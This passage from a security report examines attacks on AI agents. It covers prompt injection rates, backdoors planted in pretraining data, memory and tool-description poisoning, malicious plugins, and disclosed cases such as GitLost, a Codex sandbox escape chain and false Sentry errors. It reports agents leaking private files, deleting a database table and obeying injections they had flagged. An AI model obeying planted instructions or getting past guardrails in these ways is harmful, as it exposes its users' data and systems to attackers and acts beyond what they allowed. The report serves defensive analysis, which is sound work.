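*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds is 1%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, that chance is 95%.

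Measured results often violate the assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in another Gray Swan test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested browser agents with a fixed attack and then with up to 64 attempts, revising the text after failures. The table compares these measurements and the coding result for Opus 4.5 with the formula's predictions.

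| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, browser | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

The formula can overestimate the risk because an average rate combines easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of success per attempt in 17.5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 0.175 × 4% = 0.7%. After 200 attempts, the attack has succeeded at least once in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and the share of scenarios breached levels off at about 17.5%. These invented numbers reproduce the coding result for Opus 4.5 almost exactly, but other combinations could too.

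The formula can also underestimate the risk, as it did for GPT-5.5, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. Resending a failed text unchanged may achieve nothing. In *GitInject*, no attack on GitHub that failed in its first run succeeded in the next four.

The success rate of a single attack attempt with fixed text is therefore a poor basis for comparing models. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the fixed attacks but was twice as vulnerable to the revised ones. Stronger automated attackers widen this gap, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to them.

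### From test rates to a company's agents

These rates apply only once hostile text has reached an agent, which Nakibly and Babo's count suggests is rare outside well-known public projects. Attackers in experiments learn at once whether an attempt worked, and nobody blocks them for sending repeated suspicious messages. Real attackers may lack these advantages. On a public repository, the agent's replies may provide similar feedback, but an outsider who sends complaints to a company's private ticketing system may never learn what the agent did with them.

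The settings in the experiments are permissive but not unrealistic. Liu and colleagues switched off command approval, as many Claude Code users do. Isbarov and colleagues left out pipelines where an employee must approve each run. Refusing a run prevents all their attacks, but approving it leaves the agent as exposed as it would be without the approval step. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mentioned Anthropic's pipeline agent, 2,200 mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 mentioned Google's. These totals show how widely developers use the agents, but many of the pipelines may require approval or ignore outsiders, so fewer may be open to attack.

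How often an attack works also depends on its goal. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, revised attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer worked 40.6% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 81.4% on GPT-5.5. Attacks that had to change data in an application worked 7.9% and 28.5% of the time, respectively. A company that reads only the overall rate might overestimate the danger of unauthorised changes and underestimate the danger of false advice, which an employee or another agent may then act on.

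Prompt injection seems more likely to succeed when an agent's task is vague. *AutoDojo* grouped simulated banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. On Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user had specified the task fully, and in 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action most open. An agent that must decide what to do has less reason to reject a planted suggestion. An automation that tells an agent to fix whatever a new ticket describes also leaves most of the choice of action to the agent.

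## Data poisoning and compromised add-ons

An ordinary prompt injection affects only the runs in which an agent reads the hostile text. Poisoned material stays in something the agent uses repeatedly, so it can affect users who never saw it, long after an attacker planted it. It can be in a model's training data, an agent's stored memory, the documents the agent searches or the add-ons it loads. A malicious instruction file merged into a repository persists in a similar way.

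| Where the material is | Whom it can affect | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everyone who uses the model | Retraining without it (further training on clean data may only weaken it) |
| Stored memory | The person or team whose agent keeps the memory | Deleting the entry |
| Document collection | Anyone whose agent finds the document | Deleting the document and any copies |
| Add-on | Everyone who installs it or receives an update | Removing it and replacing any credentials it could read |

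The delay makes incidents harder to investigate, because the agent's log for the day it does something wrong may contain no hostile text from outside.

### Training data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web. They then post-train it on smaller, selected datasets to teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker may be able to get documents into the pretraining data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

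*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models impractical to poison. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models received more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size.

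The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. To poison 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, while many behaviours that are more harmful can be measured only after a model has learned to follow instructions. Gibberish is a mild result, since users would notice it and the attacker would gain no data or access. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survived post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

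Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour in agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and gave each a clean post-training. One version of the backdoor used a company's name in a file path as its trigger, so an employee's own request could activate it without any action by the attacker.

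When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger. The average success rate of a single try could therefore be as low as about 8%. Without the trigger, the agent almost never wrote the command, and it did as well as an unpoisoned agent on ordinary tests. A company that tested the agent before using it would probably find nothing wrong.

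A rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, worked for only 10.5% of requests. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test smaller amounts of poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the malicious command appeared for 1.4% of requests. This run used ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment and had a far lower success rate, so the gibberish result doesn't show that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's program. The file-path trigger might need fewer documents than the rare one, but the researchers didn't test it with smaller amounts.

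The attack's success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Commercial models would be highly vulnerable if this trend continued, but they are so much larger than the tested models that the experiment can't show whether it does. The 4-billion-parameter agent also performed poorly on ordinary test tasks, giving exactly the expected command in only 11.5% of them.

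An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is feasible to get material through collection and filtering by posting it in public discussions on web pages. Developers also train agents on records of agents at work. The 2025 study *Malice in Agentland* shows that an attacker can poison these records through the environment where the agent works, without access to the training system. A company that trained an agent on its own past tickets could be exposed in this way, because outsiders write some of them.

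A backdoored agent may still complete its assigned task. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), poisoned examples teach a coding agent to add a malicious action and then finish the original task, so an employee who checks only the result may not notice the malicious action.

The evidence that poisoning can create backdoors is strong for small models that researchers trained themselves, but weak for commercial agents. None of these studies reports a real attack on a company through poisoned training data. Write access greatly increases the potential harm, because a backdoored chatbot can only produce bad text, while an agent with a command line and cloud credentials can run an attacker's program with those credentials. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting permissions and checking actions before they run, because both can work even if nobody knows the trigger.

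### Stored memory

Memory poisoning is much easier for an outsider, who needs to influence one document that an agent reads, not a model's training. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested documents designed to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and took no part in later sessions. Such an attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it:

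*P*(success) = *P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved, if stored) × *P*(acted on, if retrieved).

For the first step, the researchers used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. Of the false memories, 500 were meant to influence conversation and 200 to influence an agent's actions. The researchers then tested 400 of these memories in new sessions, without the original document. The agent sessions ran in a simulated environment.

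Models differed most in how often they stored false memories. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 aimed at actions, so the attack could work on it in at most 7.5% of those cases, even if the other two steps always succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later steps separately, with equal numbers of false memories for each model, so their results for those steps don't reflect how rarely Sonnet 4.6 stored them.

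When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation tests, depending on the model. For agents, it succeeded in up to 66% of tests whose task was related to the false memory. These figures are a better guide than the study's 60–89% range, which the abstract describes as the share of retrieved memories that led to the intended action and the introduction describes as the rate of retrieval.

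The risk of memory poisoning also depends on the design of the agent's memory, so a company can't estimate it from the model alone. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares five memory systems over 155 series of sessions and finds that the success of poisoning varies substantially between them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests six classes of attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of 50.5%. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection don't address memory poisoning. This makes sense, because a filter on incoming text doesn't check a false statement that the agent reads from its own memory in a later session.

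According to the same study, stored procedures, which record how to do a task, are more dangerous than stored facts because they directly govern what the agent does. A false memory about where a company keeps its backups leads an agent with only read access to give a wrong answer, but an agent that also has write access might send every new backup to the wrong place. An employee who has to approve the transfer may accept it because the agent presents the location as the company's own preference.

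The experiments are good evidence that memory poisoning works, at least on some widely used models. There is much less evidence of real harm. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports, including one from Microsoft's security researchers, of web pages that can corrupt an assistant's memory and of planted recommendations that persist there. Those reports suggest that the method is practical, but they don't document a confirmed attack that changed a company's code or cloud systems.

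### Document collections

Many agents search a company's documents before they answer or act, and the search results become part of the model's input. A planted document can therefore influence every agent that finds it, including agents that belong to different employees. An attacker usually needs an employee's account to add a document to an internal handbook, but a ticketing system is also a document collection, and customers write much of what it contains.

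Researchers have attacked such collections since at least 2024, when *AgentPoison*, a study that Hu and colleagues cite, poisoned agents' memories and knowledge bases. But success rates for attacks on memory don't carry over to documents, because an agent treats a stored memory as established information about its user and may treat a document as outside material. For an attack through a document to work, the search must also select the planted document from among many others.

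Models may also be fairly cautious about documents, since they rarely followed the hostile instruction that Fu and colleagues put in a debugging document. A document that makes a false claim but gives no instruction may work better as an attack, because it contains no command for the model to refuse.

Write access can turn a single injection into lasting poisoning. Fu and colleagues also showed that an agent misled by an error message could copy the hostile text into a new project file, where it influenced another, newly started agent. An agent with permission to edit a handbook or comment on tickets could spread planted text in the same way, and deleting the original document would not remove the copies.

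This demonstration used a small test application. It shows that copying is possible, but not how often it would happen in a company's real document collection, and it isn't evidence that any such collection has been attacked.

### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what its tools do from descriptions, usually supplied by the tools' makers. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, and their descriptions are added to the text the model reads. Tool poisoning is an attack that puts hostile instructions in one of these descriptions.

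A poisoned tool can cause harm without running, because its description can lead the agent to misuse another tool. This is another form of the confused deputy problem. A company may approve a harmless-looking calendar tool after checking only what the tool can do, even though the tool's description can influence how the agent uses its write access to the cloud.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MCPTox* with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tool it used. Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model configurations, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

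The models almost never recognised the attacks, and even the one that refused most often did so in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction or tried to use the poisoned tool itself. The most successful attacks changed a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent take a different action succeeded 36.7% or 26.7% of the time, depending on how they began.

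In *MCPTox*, more capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, letting the smallest Qwen3 model reason before acting raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that capable models are better at following instructions, including hostile ones. But the models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and later results are very different.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 12 frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. The tools actually ran during the tests, and a separate server recorded any stolen test data it received. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused in 223, so some newer models recognise these attacks.

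Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a description as a prompt injection and still obeyed it. A company that read only the agent's written comments might conclude that the defence had worked.

"Success" in this study covers three outcomes. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent had sent the tool request the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the agent had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, the server had received the secret. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all tests. This measure is more cautious than the headline rate, but it leaves out unwanted tool requests that can do damage without stealing anything.

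The frameworks provided little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time against nine of them, and none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Two others had lower rates because of features designed for other purposes. A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious text stopped 20 of the 45 attack types and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected all five.

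Both studies assume that the victim has already connected a malicious server, so their rates don't measure how often companies are attacked. The studies are strong evidence that a poisoned description can misdirect an agent, but neither documents a real attack on a company. The safest models in the newer study seem much better protected than average, which is a good reason to consider the model as well as the tool before giving an agent write access.

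### Skills and plugins

Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that prepare an agent for a particular kind of work. Plugins can combine skills with tools and other programs. Both can contain ordinary malicious code, so an attack may succeed without deceiving the model.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes two studies of public skills. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. Snyk's figure is much higher partly because it includes exposed passwords, which may result from carelessness.

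Even a small share of malicious skills can affect many users, because a single popular skill may have thousands of installations. AIR, a security company, says it built a malicious skill as a demonstration and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports the takeover of 925 existing skills, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells products that screen add-ons, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Its totals also don't show how many of the agents belonged to companies.

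Criminals have used malicious skills too. In the ClawHavoc campaign, according to Trent, skills on a public marketplace directed agents to install a program that stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The evidence of real attacks is firmer for malicious skills than for poisoned training data or memory. However, Trent doesn't identify any company harmed by the campaign. The confirmed company intrusion he describes involved a poisoned software package that a coding assistant had recommended.

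Marketplaces try to prevent later tampering by recording an identifier for the exact version of a plugin they reviewed. This practice, called pinning, should ensure that users get the reviewed code even if the plugin's owner changes it afterwards. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four coding agents requested the pinned version but did not check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

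AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a malicious version could replace a harmless one without any action by the user. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the vendors' responses as of 21 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
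| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the product |

The fix is a simple check in the agent, which compares a downloaded plugin's code with the pinned version and stops if they differ. The check has to be in the agent because a marketplace can't control what the agent does after the download, so companies that had carefully reviewed their plugins still needed to update their agents. Google directed Gemini CLI users to another product, Antigravity.

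The evidence for the flaw is strong, since AIR built working demonstrations in May and two vendors changed their products. There is less reason to think attackers used it, because they would have needed control of a plugin people had already installed, and Trent mentions no victims in an account written more than a month after the disclosure.

The harm a malicious plugin can do depends largely on the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) warns that the parts of a Claude Code plugin run without isolation and inherit all of those permissions. Users approve the installation once but do not approve each script or tool the plugin later starts. If an employee can only read a repository, a malicious plugin might steal the code. If the employee can also merge and deploy changes, the plugin could alter the product that customers receive, and the company's systems would record the change as the employee's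 work.

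## Weaknesses shown by researchers in live products

Security researchers also look for weaknesses in products that companies already use. When they find one, they usually build a working demonstration, report the weakness privately to the vendor and publish an account later. A demonstration proves that an outsider could reach something protected in a particular product with particular settings. It doesn't show how many companies used those settings, or whether a criminal ever did the same. Experiments such as *GitInject* count failed attacks as well as successful ones, whereas a researcher can publish a demonstration that worked once.

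Demonstrations also differ in how much of a real attack they reproduce. Researchers may test a company's live systems with its permission, use the real product with their own accounts, or attack a copy they built of the target's setup. The further a test is from a real company's systems, the more its result depends on settings the researchers chose. Many of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against the weaknesses they describe.

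### GitLost and private repositories

GitHub Agentic Workflows run an AI agent in a repository's build pipeline. A team describes a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues or writing tests, and GitHub's software turns the description into an ordinary pipeline file. The product left public preview on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). In July, during the preview, the security company Noma disclosed a weakness in the product, which it named GitLost.

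In *GitLost*, Levi describes how outside text reached the agent through an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like a colleague's follow-up to a sales meeting and included a request for a file from a private repository. The workflow started when an automation assigned the issue to someone, and the agent then read the title and text. An attacker using this trigger would have depended on the target's automation or staff to assign the issue, though Levi found that other triggers worked too.

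The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment, but it could not change any code. mcp.directory's *GitLost* points out that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The wider access came from a separate credential that Noma had supplied.

The agent fetched the private repository's README and posted it as a public comment. Noma had used its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), and the file contained only a few words. But the agent could have published anything its credential could read. GitHub's controls limited the agent's write access to adding a comment but did not stop it from putting private text there.

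Small changes in wording determined whether the model refused or answered. The workflow settings reproduced by mcp.directory list the model as Claude Opus 4.6, although Expert Insights attributes the run to GitHub Copilot. If the settings are right, the same model resisted all 200 attacks in Anthropic's coding test. Noma's issue contained a question that an employee might have asked, with no request to run a program or steal a password. The model could not reliably determine that the person asking wasn't entitled to the answer.

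Noma told GitHub about the weakness before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that there was no code fix, that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation, and that the company had not answered questions from the technology news site The Register. As of September, nobody had reported a confirmed attack that used GitLost (Cross, 2026, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*).

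The version released in October gives agents read-only access by default and leaves writing to separate jobs with their own permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows whose owners grant direct write permission. Read-only access alone would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent in Noma's test already had only read access to code.

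In May 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had already described a similar demonstration against GitHub's MCP server. An agent read a hostile public issue and opened a pull request that exposed the names of private repositories. A user had to ask that agent to look at the issues, while the agent in GitLost started by itself.

### From an issue label to the Codex package

Depi, a company that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, investigated a path to an attack with much larger potential consequences, a supply-chain attack through OpenAI's Codex coding agent. Developers download the Codex package millions of times a month, and a malicious release could reach many of them as a routine update.

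OpenAI used Codex to suggest labels for new issues in Codex's own public repository. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's text became part of the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands only in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files, networks and other programs. The sandbox held no credentials for the repository, but the program managing the run did.

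In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that they tricked the agent into running commands, escaped from the sandbox and obtained credentials from the managing program. They then traced a route through files the pipeline saves between builds to a job with more permissions, and from there to the system that publishes the package. They conclude that the weakness gave them control of the publishing pipeline for the real package.

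Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language account *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious. Depi ran the commands and extracted the credentials in its own test environment, but did not show that it could publish a malicious release. The test also used a less strict sandbox setting than OpenAI's public configuration. In June 2026, GitHub had also limited when untrusted jobs could alter saved build files, so that step depended on the exact permissions of OpenAI's workflow. The evidence for the early steps is good, but nobody has shown that the whole attack path worked in OpenAI's own pipeline.

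OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a simple request to a model that cannot run commands. It paid Depi an initial reward of $1,000, with the final assessment due in mid-November. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the package, and users did not need to update anything.

The fix removed far more risk than a better filter could have. Choosing a label takes a few words of output, so the agent never needed to run commands. A hostile issue might still cause the new version to choose a wrong label, but the model cannot turn that mistake into an attack on the pipeline.

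### Jira, Linear and false error reports

In the best-documented ticketing case, AI helped write the flawed code and an AI agent found the flaw, but exploiting it did not require misleading a model. Snowflake, a cloud data company, had a workflow in a public GitHub repository that passed details of new issues to its internal Jira system. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, explains that the workflow inserted each issue's title into a script so that the title could run as a command. Any GitHub user could open an issue with any title, and a condition that seemed to restrict who could start the workflow let everyone through.

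A change made on 18 June 2026 introduced the flaw by replacing a safe way of handling titles with an unsafe one. Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that proposes repairs to code, co-authored the change. The workflow held a credential for a Snowflake Jira account. The security company Wiz found the flaw on 23 June with its Red Agent, an AI agent that searches for weaknesses and tests them.

The agent obtained the credential, which gave read access to Jira projects for engineering, security compliance and bug bounty reports (flaw reports that a company pays outside researchers for). The bug bounty reports could be especially useful to an attacker if they described flaws that Snowflake had not yet fixed. When its first attempt failed, the agent worked out why and corrected it. Wiz says the agent did all this without human intervention, but Nagli also describes parts of the attack as the team's own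 work, so it isn't entirely clear how independently the agent acted.

Snowflake fixed the workflow and replaced the credential on the day Wiz reported the flaw. All the unusual requests in its audit logs came from Wiz's addresses, and Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from a real company's live system and establishes that nobody else used the path while it was open. It doesn't show that AI tools introduce such flaws more often than programmers do. The unsafe pattern is old, and automatic tests or a careful reviewer could have caught it, whoever wrote the code.

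A demonstration with Linear, another ticketing system, had a more dramatic result but is weaker evidence. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a controlled test by Eve Security in which a developer asked the Cursor coding agent to carry out a ticket. The agent loaded a skill to help it work with tickets, and the skill contained a hostile instruction to delete a table of insurance claims. The agent deleted the table through a database connection that gave it permission to delete data.

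Migdal reports no response from Linear or Cursor, and the test didn't identify a specific flaw for either company to fix. Eve Security built the scenario itself, so the "production table" in the article's title was part of a demonstration and no customer lost any claims. The test does confirm that a coding agent may obey a destructive instruction in a skill. Migdal recommends placing a security product between agents and the systems they use, but doesn't discuss the simpler option of giving the agent a database account that can't delete tables.

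Neither case tested the AI agents built into Jira or ServiceNow. Snowflake's Jira was the destination of the attack, and the Linear ticket only provided a reason to load the skill. A third disclosure, involving Sentry, is closer to an attack through a ticket. Sentry records errors in running software, and developers ask agents to fix unresolved errors much as they might ask them to work through a list of tickets.

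Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, found that outsiders could send false errors containing hostile instructions to a company's Sentry account. An agent that read the errors could follow those instructions with whatever permissions it got from the developer's computer account. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of Tenet's controlled tests and worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. This is consistent with *CARI*, in which agents were much more likely to obey instructions in error messages than in documents.

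HackRead's *Agentjacking* reports that, beyond Tenet's own test systems, AI agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code. It also reports that Tenet had identified 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys by 17 June 2026. Those keys let outsiders submit errors, but an organisation is at risk only if an agent reads the errors and can act on them, so the 2,388 figure counts open entry points rather than vulnerable agents. The 100-company figure is more worrying because it shows that the whole path from submitted error to executed code existed at many companies at once.

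Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet's view that the danger lies in the agent's "implicit trust" in what Sentry returns. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Sentry acknowledged the report but called the weakness "technically not defensible" at the platform level. That position is understandable, since an error tracker has to accept reports from software running on other people's devices and can't easily tell which are genuine. Companies that use coding agents are therefore left to decide what an agent may do after reading an error report.

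### Agents that operate cloud systems

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent had a flaw that attackers could exploit without deceptive text. PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* explains that anyone with a valid Azure account could connect to the channel that carried another customer's agent activity. The agent could restart services, roll back software releases and connect to systems such as ServiceNow. A researcher at the security company Enclave watched an agent at work and saw live deployment credentials.

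The flaw let an outsider observe the agent but not control it. The credentials might still have let an attacker make changes elsewhere, so a flaw that only exposes information can lead to write access. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, appeared on 2 April 2026, and Enclave published its account on 20 April. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", according to Exploit Intel's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

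There is less public evidence about a second, later flaw in the same agent. Premiere PC's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege vulnerabilities* describes a missing permission check that could let someone with some access gain more. Forkast News reports that Microsoft fixed this flaw on its own servers too and that nobody had published a demonstration. Microsoft's listing is good evidence that the flaw existed, but outsiders have little basis for judging how easily an attacker could have used it.

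The security vendor Straiker demonstrated an attack in which outside text reached an agent through false monitoring data from an online shop. The agent, built on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, monitored the shop and could repair its systems without asking for approval. It treated the false data as a genuine alert and, as its repair, started a program with extensive permissions. The program encrypted the shop's files and replaced its front page with a ransom demand, then withstood the agent's recovery attempts for 20 minutes.

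This demonstration shows how an attacker can use an agent's repair powers, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in Bedrock, because the agent's builder decides what it may start and with which permissions. An agent that could restart the shop's existing programs but not start a new one with such wide access could have handled many ordinary faults and would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Attackers may also reach the cloud through a developer's computer. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. A configuration file in a downloaded repository could start a program chosen by the attacker without the developer's consent. The program inherited the developer's AWS credentials, so it could do whatever the developer could do in the cloud. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon patched it on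 12 May.

### Errors of judgement and ordinary software flaws

These cases fall into two groups, depending on whether the attack would have worked against a model that never obeyed planted instructions.

| Case | Where researchers showed it | Did a model have to obey planted text? |
|---|---|---|
| GitLost | The real product, with Noma's own repositories | Yes |
| Codex package | Depi's test environment | Yes, for the first step |
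| Snowflake's Jira | Snowflake's live systems | No |
| Linear ticket | Eve Security's controlled demonstration | Yes |
| False Sentry errors | Controlled tests and agents at more than 100 companies | Yes |
| Azure SRE Agent, exposed activity | Microsoft's live service | No |
| False monitoring data | Straiker's demonstration | Yes |

A programmer can usually remove a flaw completely when the repair doesn't depend on how attackers word their messages. For example, Snowflake went back to handling titles as data, and Microsoft could make its channel reject outsiders. Codex had a similar flaw in 2025 in how it processed branch names. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust could use it to obtain GitHub credentials. OpenAI responded with stricter input checks and tighter control of credentials, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*.

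Vendors have no complete fix for attacks that rely on a model obeying planted text. Noma got past GitHub's guardrails by rewording its request. SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* reports that Levi therefore recommends isolation, review and narrower credentials over trying to filter out the injection.

Many serious attacks need both a model error and a software flaw. In Depi's test, the model's error allowed the attacker to run commands, and a weakness in the sandbox exposed the credentials. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar combination in Claude Code's GitHub pipeline agent, where an outsider who influenced the model might have directed its file-reading tool to sensitive files on the machine running the pipeline. The software flaw is easier to fix than the model's error, and fixing it can make that error nearly harmless.

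Choosing a model that better resists prompt injection would not have protected a company from the Snowflake or Azure flaws, even though both involved AI products. The latest security patches would not have helped the developer in the Linear demonstration, because every program involved worked as designed.

### The dispute over what vendors must fix

Vendors reject some reports by arguing that the attack abused trust the user had already granted. Developers defended GitHub with this argument after Noma published GitLost. In comments that mcp.directory reproduces, they point out that the researchers had created a credential with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answered the public. GitHub advises customers in its documentation to limit an agent's access to the repositories it needs. On this view, GitLost is a misconfiguration, and GitHub can't prevent customers from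 granting too much access.

mcp.directory accepts that Noma chose the setting, but answers that a demonstration always has to create the condition it tests. What matters is how many organisations have an agent with the same combination of broad access and public input. BlueFlag's data on agents' tokens suggest that broad access is common, but nobody has measured how many of those agents also respond to public issues, so the risk from GitLost remains unknown.

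Anthropic also defends a limit on what its automated checks should achieve. *A Simple Website Summary Just Exposed the Limits of AI Coding Guardrails* (Smith, 2026) describes a test in which security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a website while a classifier, rather than a person, checked its actions. Material from the site led the agent to run hostile code in 60% to 80% of attempts, depending on the version of the test. When the agent detected the problem and tried to clean up, the classifier blocked the attempt.

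Anthropic had cited a 0% attack success rate in an outside evaluation, but that evaluation covered 72 fixed scenarios, and this attack was not among them. The company closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to patch. It maintains that the classifier is a best-effort defense with no guarantees, and that real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

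Anthropic is probably right, technically, that the classifier isn't a security boundary. A model that judges actions can make mistakes, and no test of fixed scenarios can rule that out. But the classifier is the default for many users, and those who accept it and never set up isolation are relying on it. Anthropic can fairly decline to promise that the classifier will stop every attack, but it still has to choose a safe default or make the remaining danger obvious.

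A bug bounty programme's scope determines who gets paid, but a flaw outside it can still endanger anyone who uses the affected feature. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which publishes reports of software flaws, told OpenAI in February about a weakness in Codex. In April, OpenAI rejected the report as outside its bounty programme. The Initiative replied that it wanted no reward and asked when a fix would be ready. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The Initiative then published a warning on 28 April, with no fix available.

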